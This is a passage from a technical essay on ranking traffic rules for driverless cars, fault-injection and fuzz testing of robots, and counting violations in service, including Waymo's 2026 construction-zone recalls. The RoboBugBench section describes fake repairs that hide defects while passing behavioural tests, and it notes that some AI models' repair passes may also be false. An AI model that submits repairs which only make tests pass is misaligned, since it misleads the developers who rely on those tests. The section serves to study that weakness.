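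The score should measure how badly an option breaks the rule. If any speed above a 45 km/h limit scored 1, a car already doing 46 could speed up to 80 without raising its score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess speed. If a collision with a person is unavoidable, the score could be the energy transferred to that person's body, so that the car still brakes as hard as possible.

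Many planners instead give each rule a weight and add up the penalties for violations, so a minor rule can eventually outweigh a major one. Suppose passing a stopped school bus adds 100 penalty points and blocking another vehicle adds 2 points per second. After 50 seconds of blocking, the planner would pass the bus. Under a strict ranking that puts the school bus rule higher, it would stay stopped no matter how long it blocked the other vehicle.

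A ranking also settles the yard vehicle's conflict between staying still after an emergency stop and leaving the forklift lane within 10 seconds. If the emergency-stop rule ranks higher, a vehicle stopped in the lane for a minute stays there and records a 50-second violation of the lane rule. The designers can then see how often this happens and perhaps move the lane.

### Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle

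Planning that breaks the least important rules when it cannot obey them all is called minimum-violation planning. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use the example of a car whose lane is blocked by a broken-down vehicle. Suppose the line beside it is solid. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The car compares five paths:

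| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass but do not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass and stay out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Drive into the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. These multipliers are large enough that lower-ranked rules can never outweigh a higher one. For instance, the lane score runs only from 0 to 3, so it cannot make up for one extra point of lost progress, which counts for 4. The car therefore crosses the line and returns as soon as it can.

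If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle indefinitely. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the rules about lane lines rank above the minimum speed, and in one scenario the planner stops the car instead of changing lanes. Halder and colleagues' 12-rule list for a simulated junction also puts lane-keeping above traffic flow and the schedule, so a car using it would probably wait behind the broken-down vehicle, unlike the car in their example.

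Another approach is to write the exception into the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line with an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle:

`G(cross_solid_line -> (lane_blocked & oncoming_clear))`

Under this rule, the car commits no violation when it passes. An exception is easier for a regulator to check, but someone has to think of every case in advance. A ranking also covers unforeseen conflicts, though it may produce behaviour that nobody approved. The monitor needs the same exception or ranking as the planner. If its rule is "never cross a solid line", it will stop the car halfway through the manoeuvre.

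Halder and colleagues recommend that a remote operator or an automated check approve each deliberate violation. If approval is refused, the car makes a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The San Francisco power cut showed that a fleet cannot rely on operators alone for these approvals.

### Problems with strict rankings

A strict ranking can give too much weight to tiny differences. If one path scores 3.005 on the top rule and another scores 3.006, the first wins even if it is far worse on every other rule. Halder and colleagues therefore sort the scores into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall into a higher one. Wide bands can hide differences that matter, so designers have to justify the boundaries as they would any other safety limit.

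Some rankings also lead to questionable choices. In one example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That may be reasonable in this case, but the same ranking treats a light scrape that is the car's fault as worse than a fatal collision that is not. Ranking harm to people above fault would avoid this. Censi and colleagues think that national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set such priorities.

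A planner that does not look far enough ahead can end up having to break a rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that legally begins to overtake a long truck, then reaches a sign that restricts overtaking before it can get back into its lane. Halder and colleagues' planner looks three seconds ahead, which is only 60 m at 20 m/s. It took 0.38 seconds on average to choose a path, and they have tested it only in simulation.

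A long list of ranked rules may also cover less than it seems. The 25-rule catalogue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes rules for turn signals and lane selection that can never register a violation. Anyone judging such a list should ask for an example of each rule being broken.

Rankings can also help testers judge recorded drives. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that fails a drive if it can find another possible path that breaks the ranked rules less. For example, it would fail a car that passed a school bus when it could have stayed still, but not one that crossed a solid line because every alternative was worse.

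### Should a driverless car speed to match traffic?

If the limit on a motorway is 65 mph and most traffic is doing 75, a driverless car has to either break the law or drive more slowly than the vehicles around it. Its designers have to decide whether obeying the speed limit takes priority over keeping up with traffic. Halder and colleagues rank the speed limit first.

The case for matching traffic rests largely on David Solomon's 1964 study of rural highways in the United States. Solomon found that drivers near the average speed had fewer crashes than those going much faster or much slower. In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov of Google's driverless-car project told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph, because driving more slowly than traffic could be dangerous.

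The evidence that slow drivers are more likely to crash is weaker than it looks. Solomon's slow vehicles included some that were slowing to turn. When West and Dunn left out turning vehicles in a 1971 study, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. In Adelaide, Kloeden and colleagues compared cars in injury crashes with other cars at the same places. On roads with a 60 km/h limit, they found that the risk roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit and that slower cars had no added risk.

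Higher speeds also make crashes more severe. A car at 75 mph has a third more kinetic energy than one at 65. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson estimated that deaths rise with roughly the fourth power of average traffic speed, so a 5 per cent increase in speed would mean about 22 per cent more deaths. But his estimate is for traffic as a whole and doesn't cover the case where one car keeps to the limit while the others exceed it.

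A slower car creates some danger. A driver approaching it 10 mph faster closes a 100 m gap in about 22 seconds. That is plenty of time for an attentive driver, but not for one looking at a phone. The driverless car can reduce this risk legally by keeping to the slow lane.

The law mostly favours keeping to the speed limit. California bans driving so slowly that it blocks normal traffic, but exempts drivers who are complying with the law. Its rules for driverless cars require them to follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to enhance safety. That exception could cover speeding briefly to avoid a collision, but it is hard to justify routine speeding that way. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping also requires cars to obey local traffic rules.

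Waymo designs its driverless cars to follow posted speed limits, while Tesla's supervised system, for which a human driver remains responsible, has offered settings in which the car exceeds them. In October 2025, NHTSA contacted Tesla about one of these settings, called "Mad Max".

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning similar cars to keep to the limit or match traffic on the same roads, then comparing injuries to everyone involved. Regulators would have to permit the speeding. If cars had one injury crash per million miles, the trial would need about 350 million miles under each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference. Near misses and hard braking by the drivers behind could give an earlier indication, as long as those measures also predict injuries.

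Until there is such evidence, the speed limit should rank above traffic flow. If a trial showed that matching traffic reduced injuries on motorways, regulators could write an exception for those roads. The exception should not apply on city streets, where even a small increase in speed makes a collision more likely to kill a pedestrian.

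## Testing for violations with injected faults

The yard vehicle may keep to its speed limit for months only because its speed sensor has never failed. Testers therefore send the vehicle a bad reading on purpose and check whether it breaks a safety invariant. They usually do this in a simulator, where a speeding vehicle cannot hurt anyone.

Much of the evidence on this kind of robustness testing comes from two programmes at Carnegie Mellon University. Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA) produced the group's 2018 results, and Robustness Inside-Out Testing (RIOT) produced its 2021 results.

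### The test procedure

For the yard vehicle, the procedure that Hutchison and colleagues used in ASTAA would look like this:

1. Testers list the messages that the components exchange, the steps for starting and stopping the vehicle, and its invariants.
2. They start the vehicle in a simulator and give it a normal task, such as driving from the gate to the loading area.
3. A program placed between two components changes chosen message fields to exceptional values, such as NaN, −1 or the largest possible integer.
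4. It passes on everything else unchanged, so the vehicle keeps driving.
5. Monitors check the invariants throughout the run, while other checks look for software crashes and hangs.
6. If the run fails, testers cut its log down to the messages and values that caused the failure.

Each change is a short instruction, such as "in all speed messages between 12.0 and 12.5 seconds, set the speed to NaN". ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the values from a list that the group built over years of testing. In an earlier project called Ballista, a list like this exposed 57 functions that could crash an operating system after a single bad call.

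The monitor that judges the test should use the simulator's true speed. If it used the altered messages, a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s with its speed reading stuck at 3 m/s would pass. The vehicle's own monitor should also run, so the test can show whether it trips in time.

### Keeping the vehicle driving

Testers can often test ordinary software by calling one function with a bad value. A robot first has to start up and reach the right mode, and its next sensor readings depend on how it moves. Suppose testers change one recorded speed in a drive from 4 m/s to 3 m/s. The driving program commands more acceleration, but the next reading is still 4 m/s because recorded readings don't respond to commands. In a live simulation, the vehicle speeds up and the later readings reflect the change.

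Hutchison and colleagues could determine for 133 bugs whether normal messages had to surround the faulty one. For 74 of them, they did:

| Normal messages needed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Before the fault, to start the system or put it in the right mode | 36 |
| After the fault, so that the bad value can take effect | 14 |
| Both before and after | 24 |

For example, the speed check failed only after earlier messages had put the vehicle in reverse. Other bugs take time to appear. If a program averages its last ten speed readings, one NaN reading makes the average NaN for half a second, so testers have to keep the vehicle running to see what it does during that time.

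Recordings are still useful for testing components without feedback, such as a planner that receives a map and returns a route. More than half of the bugs ASTAA found came from testing components separately. Zizyte and colleagues also altered recordings in their 2021 tests, so those tests may have missed violations that build up as a robot responds to its own movements.

ASTAA's testers often left timestamps and sequence numbers unchanged, because the software mostly rejected messages with bad values there. This helped them reach deeper bugs, but it can miss problems caused by late messages, and a half-second delay adds 2.5 m to the yard vehicle's stopping distance. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests on real computing hardware connected to a simulated road. These tests introduce delays, misalign sensors, and flip individual bits in the processors.

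Injecting faults at random times can waste many runs because a NaN speed reading, for example, may have no effect while the vehicle is parked. The tests in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) inject faulty commands near decision points and the edges of restricted zones. In the yard, a good time to inject a fault would be just before the vehicle enters the loading area.

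### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failing run may contain thousands of messages. In delta debugging, a program removes part of the log and replays the rest. If the failure still occurs, the program leaves that part out and tries removing more. Testers then vary the remaining fields to find out which values matter. Some systems cannot replay a log, so their developers have to work from the full record of the failure.

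Developers may also doubt that a failure could happen outside a test. When ASTAA found that a robot's arm could swing to an unlimited negative angle and hit its base, the developers dismissed the test input as implausible. They fixed the bug only after triggering it by accident a few weeks later and damaging the real robot.

RIOT is meant to settle such doubts by looking for an input from outside the robot that triggers the bug. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues demonstrate this on Husky, a small rover, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*. They first made its navigation program crash by altering a recording of a few thousand messages. Delta debugging reduced these to one map update, and further tests showed that the program crashed when the product of two of the update's fields was negative or very large.

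The researchers then varied the rover's external inputs and found that destinations in a narrow strip of the map produced such values. Random testing would have hit the strip roughly once in 26,000 attempts, so it would have needed about 60,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of a hit. The example shows that the search works, but the original rover did not have this weakness. The researchers had to modify its software slightly to connect the map update to those inputs.

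### What the two programmes found

The 2018 paper covers more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. ASTAA had tested 17 systems, but the group could not publish results for the others.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many bugs did crash and hang checks find? | 100, or about 69% |
| How many needed invariant checks in one system with a safety specification? | 64% |
| How much bad data did a bug need? | One value in one field, once: 42%; several fields in one message, once: 22%; repeated bad data: 8%; none: about 5% |
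| Could checks on incoming data have prevented it? | 58 by checking single values; 40 by checking that values agree; 14 by neither |

A single-value check would reject a speed of NaN, and a consistency check would reject a map whose stated width and height do not match the amount of data in it. Both take little work, and together they would have prevented most of the bugs, so developers should add them before relying on a monitor to handle the effects of bad data.

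One bad value was often enough to trigger a bug, but the rest of the message still mattered because some bugs appeared only when as many as 10 to 14 fields met certain conditions. Even if each of 14 fields in a random message had a 50% chance of meeting its condition, only about one message in 16,000 would meet them all. Changing one field in a real message avoids this problem because the other fields already have realistic values.

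Zizyte and colleagues counted violations separately in nine systems:

| System | Bugs | Invariant violations |
|---|---|---|
| A: ground-vehicle platform, with a safety specification | 27 | 22 |
| B: search-and-rescue robot | 2 | 1 |
| C: robot middleware | 8 | 4 |
| D: robot middleware | 1 | 1 |
| E: human-assistance robot | 3 | 1 |
| ArduPilot drone software | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
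| TurtleBot rover | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One robot arm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 38 |

The paper's text and table differ on two systems. According to the text, all of System B's bugs were violations, as was one of System C's three bugs. If the text is right and System B had two bugs, the total becomes 36 violations among 70 bugs, still about half.

### What the counts depend on

Violations made up 81 per cent of the bugs in System A and 33 per cent in the other eight systems combined. Only System A's developers supplied a concrete safety specification, so it may simply have had more rules to break. The share of violations therefore depends on the rules as well as the software, and is not a reliable predictor of how many violations a new robot will have.

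For the other systems, testers had to infer the rules, which can lead them to report correct behavior as a bug. The 2018 results suggest that this was uncommon, since developers fixed most of the 19 bugs that broke inferred rules.

Neither study had a control group, so the results do not show how many of the same bugs ordinary testing would have found. Most of the 2018 systems were prototypes. The 2021 systems were more mature, but the researchers counted bugs in them in two ways. For proprietary systems, each diagnosed report to the developers usually counted as one bug. For open-source robots, each failure caused by altering one field in one test scenario counted as a bug, so a single coding mistake could count several times.

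The two studies still establish that invariant checks find real faults that crash checks miss, but many test tools do not focus on invariants. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) lists five fuzzing tools, which test robots with large numbers of generated inputs. Four of them check mainly for software crashes, memory errors and problems between programs running at the same time. Some tools do monitor the robot's behaviour. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), RoboFuzz can check invariants, and RVFuzzer changes a vehicle's control settings and looks for unstable movement.

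### Drone commands that the software ignored

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a comparison with ordinary testing. It presents SaFUZZ, which sends drones valid commands at awkward moments, sometimes with wind or GPS noise. The researchers tested a frozen copy of their own group's search-and-rescue drone software.

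SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours. Seventy-seven runs failed, which the researchers reduced to 11 distinct cases. Three were false alarms, because the program judging the tests did not account for the autopilot treating two of its modes as the same. The other eight were real, and the developers found only one of them in the 18 months after the researchers froze their copy of the autopilot, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

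This is good evidence that the method finds faults that ordinary testing misses. It does not show which method finds more faults for the same effort, because the developers were also building new features and were not looking specifically for these faults.

In one case, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. The result depended on when the command arrived:

| Delay before the command | Runs that failed |
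|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 100% |
| 1–5 seconds | 65% |
| 5–10 seconds | 0% |

The command worked only after the autopilot switched from take-off mode to the mode in which it follows the onboard program. A tester who always waited six seconds would have missed the fault.

SaFUZZ also separates invalid tests from passes. If a command meant for a hovering drone arrives after the drone has started to land, the run gives no information about hovering. The yard vehicle's tests need the same category, for instance when a run ends before the testers inject the NaN. For real failures, SaFUZZ runs more tests under similar conditions and draws a fault tree of the smallest combinations of conditions that cause the failure.

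The researchers also tested six of the eight faults in field flights. They left out one involving GPS noise, which they could not easily control outdoors, and one that could have crashed the drone on landing.

### Checking that a repair works

After repairing a fault, developers run the tests again, but a robot can pass them without a proper repair. For example, a vehicle that never moves won't speed or hit anyone. The tests therefore also need to include a normal task, such as reaching the loading area within a minute.

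Even tests that check a robot's behaviour may not be enough to show that a defect has been fixed. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collects 33 real defects from a widely used robot navigation system. Its tests detect six of them mainly by checking whether the software keeps running, and the other 27 by checking how the robot behaves. For 11 of the defects, Tuzikov wrote fake repairs that hid the failure without fixing its cause, and all 11 passed the behavioural tests.

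In one of these defects, setting a parameter to zero made the program divide by zero. The fake repair accepted new values for the parameter and reported success, but stored them in a variable that nothing used. The robot no longer failed, but it ignored legitimate changes to the setting, and its movements did not reveal this.

The original tests checked whether each run fell within an acceptable range. Comparing the whole set of runs with those of a properly repaired robot exposed four of the fake repairs without rejecting any of five correct ones. A stricter comparison exposed seven but rejected one correct repair. No rule can detect a fake repair that leaves the recorded data unchanged, so testers would have to record more data, such as the parameter value the program actually uses.

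Random variation also affects whether a repair passes. The tests required a repair to pass three runs in a row. A correct repair that passes 90 per cent of single runs would pass all three only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). More runs help only if testers also decide how many failures to allow. If the rule protects people, testers also need to investigate any unexplained failure.

Behavioural defects were also harder to repair. Three AI models, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, each had one attempt at every defect. Their repairs passed in 12 of 18 attempts on defects for which the tests checked whether the software kept running, but in 18 of 81 attempts on behavioural defects. Some of these passes may also be false, given how easily fake repairs passed the tests.

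### Testing without written rules

If nobody has written invariants, a program can learn what normal runs look like and report unusual ones. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, recorded how robot software used the processor and memory during normal runs. A program sorted these runs into groups. It then gave each new run a score:

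*score = distance from the group's centre ÷ average distance of the group's own runs*

The program used the group that gave the lowest score and reported an anomaly if the result was above 1. The researchers tried three ways of recording the runs and compared the reports with invariants that they had written by hand:

| What the detector used | Research robot: violations found | Research robot: false alarms | Fetch: violations found | Fetch: false alarms |
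|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Log of memory accesses | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Counts of instructions and memory operations | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Software crashes only | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of reports that did not match a violation. Some of those reports may have been of real dangers that the handwritten rules missed.

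The best detector found far more violations than crash checks did, but still missed half of Fetch's. None of the detectors used the values in messages, so they could not detect violations that appeared only there, such as speeding. The yard vehicle's program, for example, uses no more memory at 8 m/s than at 5, so its memory use would not reveal that it was speeding. Learned detectors are therefore a poor substitute for a rule that checks speed, though they can help testers choose which runs to examine and which rules to write next.

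Newer detectors monitor the driving itself. *EvoEye* (2026) compares one, on Apollo, with another learned detector and two simple measures, time to collision and the RSS following distance. Any learned detector should be compared with simple measures like these, because a simple formula is much easier to check.

### Searching simulated traffic for broken rules

Driving software can also break a rule when all its data is correct. To find such cases, testers change the traffic around the car instead of its messages. AV-Fuzzer, an early tool described in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), keeps the simulated scenes that came closest to a safety violation, combines and alters them, and then searches for violations among the most dangerous results.

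Testers can also calculate the hardest situations directly. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo, Autoware and two other open autopilots this way. They chose positions and speeds at which crossing or merging was just possible, and made sure that a safe course of action existed. The tests still exposed collisions, software failures and broken traffic rules. Many collisions happened because the autopilot approached a junction carefully but then overestimated the car's ability to get across.

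The latest searches cover more of the law. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, present SLaFE, in which a language model turns each law into the conditions for breaking it. The search then scores each scene by how close it brings the car to a violation:

*score = area the car can reach where it would break the rule ÷ total area it can reach*

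If a car can reach 200 m² of road and 50 m² of that is a crossing with a pedestrian on it, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. SLaFE raises the score by moving vehicles out of the forbidden area or placing other vehicles where the car could legally go.

In tests on Apollo 7.0, SLaFE made the car break all ten of the chosen traffic rules. An older tool, VioHawk, managed nine, and none of the other five tools managed more than three. Some of the times to the first violation were:

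| Rule | VioHawk | SLaFE |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cross on red | 10 min 10 s | 3 min 24 s |
| Do not hinder other vehicles when overtaking | 20 min 57 s | 20 min 28 s |
| Do not pass a vehicle that has stopped at a crossing | Not found | 2 min 11 s |
| Do not drive over a crossing with a pedestrian at it | 5 min 22 s | 3 min 29 s |
| Do not park within 20 feet of a crossing | 6 min 47 s | 7 min 39 s |

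SLaFE averaged 5.1 minutes per rule, while VioHawk averaged 9.0 minutes on the nine rules it broke. The advantage came largely from reusing promising scenes across similar rules. Without this reuse, SLaFE broke nine rules and averaged 8.6 minutes, almost the same as VioHawk.

The car broke all ten rules, but the search needed only one example of each, and four of the rules were about parking. The result therefore doesn't show that the car usually breaks the rules, and it is more useful as a list of faults to investigate than as a measure of how safely Apollo drives.

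### Tests that no car could pass

A search that rewards danger can create situations in which the car has no safe option. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected analyses of who caused the simulated collisions in earlier studies:

| Test method | Collisions | Caused by other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |
| Random starting positions, with other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |

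Counting all 192 AV-Fuzzer collisions as faults in the driving software would have overstated the number of faults almost fivefold. The yard vehicle needs 4.6 m to stop from 5 m/s, so it cannot pass a test in which a person steps out 3 m ahead at that speed. This may be a reason to lower the speed limit, but the braking software has not failed.

A test can also be too easy. If the person steps out 20 m ahead, the vehicle stops in time even if its brakes act three seconds late. At 4.7 m, it passes only if the brakes act within about 0.3 seconds, so this distance is a much better test of the braking delay.

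Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most did not behave consistently across harder and easier tests. Some passed a hard test and failed an easier one. A vehicle that stops for a person at 4.7 m might not stop for one at 6 m, so testers have to cover the easier cases too.

Companies may find these searches difficult to adopt. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) thought that searching for traffic violations was promising, but many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not freely change. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) found that published safety reports from companies including Waymo and Uber mainly described normal driving and did not mention injecting faults in simulation. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, so an assessor should ask them which faults they injected,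 which invariants they used to judge the runs and how many runs were invalid.

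## Detecting violations in service and judging the evidence

Tests cover only the situations that testers or their search programs generate. Once the yard vehicle is in service, its operators can count how often it breaks its safety invariants in real conditions. They should count every violation, including those that hurt nobody, because violations are usually far more common than collisions and reveal a fault sooner.

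Suppose a fault makes the vehicle exceed 5 m/s twice a week, and one time in 100, somebody is standing too close for it to stop in time. On average, nearly a year will pass before the first collision, but operators who count violations will have two to investigate in the first week. On public roads, the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall led to 12 citations and no reported collisions.

### What to log

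A count of violations alone doesn't distinguish 0.2 seconds at 5.2 m/s in an empty yard from 20 seconds at 8 m/s past the loaders, so the log needs enough detail to tell them apart.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The rule, time, place, worst margin and duration | Shows how serious the violation was |
| Distance to the nearest person | Shows how close it came to causing harm |
| Versions of the software, map and rules | Shows whether the problem began with a particular release |
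| Sensor data and commands from 30 seconds before to 10 seconds after | Lets engineers replay the event in a simulator |
| Whether the monitor tripped and what the vehicle did next | Reveals late trips, false trips and poor responses |
| Every similar situation that ended without a violation | Gives the number to divide by |

The vehicle's own log will leave out some of the worst violations. If a car's software fails to recognise the cones closing a lane, a rule that begins "if the lane ahead is closed" never applies, so the log contains no violation even as the car drives among construction workers.

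Operators therefore need evidence from outside the vehicle. They can compare the cars' recorded positions with road agencies' lists of planned closures, and collect reports from police, remote staff and passengers. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a freeway construction zone in May with police in pursuit. Somebody also has to read what comes in, since on the Welsh railway the only error message appeared in a room where no staff normally sat.

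### Encounters, not miles

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives a million miles in each of two months. In the first month, the cars come to 50 closed lanes and enter five of them. In the second, with more roadworks under way, they come to 500 and enter ten. Entries per mile double, but the share of closed lanes entered falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

The total number of violations still matters to the workers, because twice as many cars drove at them. But to find out whether the software has improved, an engineer should divide that total by the number of encounters, the occasions on which the car could have broken the rule.

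Engineers have to define an encounter before they start counting, and they can easily define it too narrowly. In May 2026, seven of Waymo's cars entered closed lanes by driving between the cones from the open lane alongside. A count that defined an encounter as "a closure across the car's own lane" would have left out these cases.

### Waymo in freeway construction zones

Waymo described those entries and six earlier ones in a recall report to NHTSA, the federal regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The report covers the events up to early July. The accounts of the autumn events come from Wilkins, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

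| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
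| 8 June | Its Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones |
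| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

According to the June report, cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a ranking fault like the one at school buses. The new software addressed both causes. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which was sensible because it limits the danger when the car has already made the mistake. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

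The June recall was not enough. According to Wilkins, the autumn recall again concerns cars that failed to properly recognise and avoid closed lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth generation. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, so a company that counted only collisions would have had nothing to investigate.

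The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Keeping cars away from closures is a legitimate way to protect workers, but it only reduces the number of encounters. It doesn't help when a car meets a closure anyway, as three cars did three days after the update.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then acted. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones despite restrictions and corrective action after the May events. The DMV also pointed to a car that appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

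The order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo went further and stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had been running them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

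The other November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing the recall. Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

Accounts differ on when the last three entries happened. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 5 November, while the federal filing gives 9 November. The later date fits better with KQED, which reported on 17 November that the entries had happened the week before.

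### When is a fix proven?

According to Potter, before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That reliability has to be expressed as a number, which statistics can provide.

Suppose a car breaks a rule in a proportion *p* of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *N* of them without a violation is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

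*(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 encounters with no violations, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000 they need 3,000 clean encounters. If violations do occur, the bound rises:

| Violations in *N* encounters | Upper bound on the rate | With 3,000 encounters |
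|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*N* | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*N* | 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 6.3/*N* | 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 7.8/*N* | 1 in 390 |

A clean record can easily come from luck. If the cars used to enter one closed lane in 500 and the fix did nothing, they would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 500 closures without an entry. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the autumn recall lists entries from 1 October, 14 weeks later. Even if no car entered a closed lane during those weeks, that would be weak evidence that the fix worked unless Waymo knew how many closures the cars had met.

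The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but a fleet's encounters often aren't. All 13 entries in the June report happened on three dates. Cars with the same software that pass the same badly placed cones on the same night will tend to make the same mistake, so ten of them are closer to one test than to ten. If 300 encounters come from 30 closures with ten cars at each, it is safest to set *N* to 30, which gives a bound of about 1 in 10.

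The encounters with closures also have to be comparable. If Waymo routes its cars around difficult closures and they meet only well-lit ones with a continuous line of cones, a clean record shows only that they can handle closures like those. After a software update, engineers can keep the count from the previous release only if they can show that the update didn't change how the car recognises closures or ranks them against other hazards. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update to something that seemed unrelated.

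Engineers should choose *N* in advance and count every attempt. Suppose the true violation rate is 1 in 500 encounters and a company requires 1,500 clean encounters before accepting a fix. An ineffective fix has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the company makes a small change after each failure and starts again, ten ineffective fixes have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one pass.

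Using driverless cars to gather thousands of encounters with lane closures would put workers at risk while the company learns whether its fix works. Trained drivers can supervise the cars instead, as they still do in Waymo's freeway tests. Each time a driver takes over to keep the car out of a closed lane, engineers should replay the event without the takeover and count a violation if the car would have gone in. Simulations of all 24 entries are also a good first test, but they can't replace new closures because engineers may have tuned the software to the old ones.

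Even then, the cars could return in stages, starting with a few in one area. In June, the first cars went back to freeways four days before the whole fleet had the new software. An assessor should ask whether only updated cars went back.

### Speeding claims and crash statistics

A few reports of violations can establish little without a count of how often the vehicles encountered the relevant situation. For example, a petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. The review covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year, with four reports and no crashes or injuries.

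Three of the four reports are social-media posts that the petitioner supplied. The fourth may be the petition itself, which has a number in the agency's complaint system. So all four may come from one person, who had a reason to pick videos that support the claim.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) noted that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The speeding allegation is still under review.

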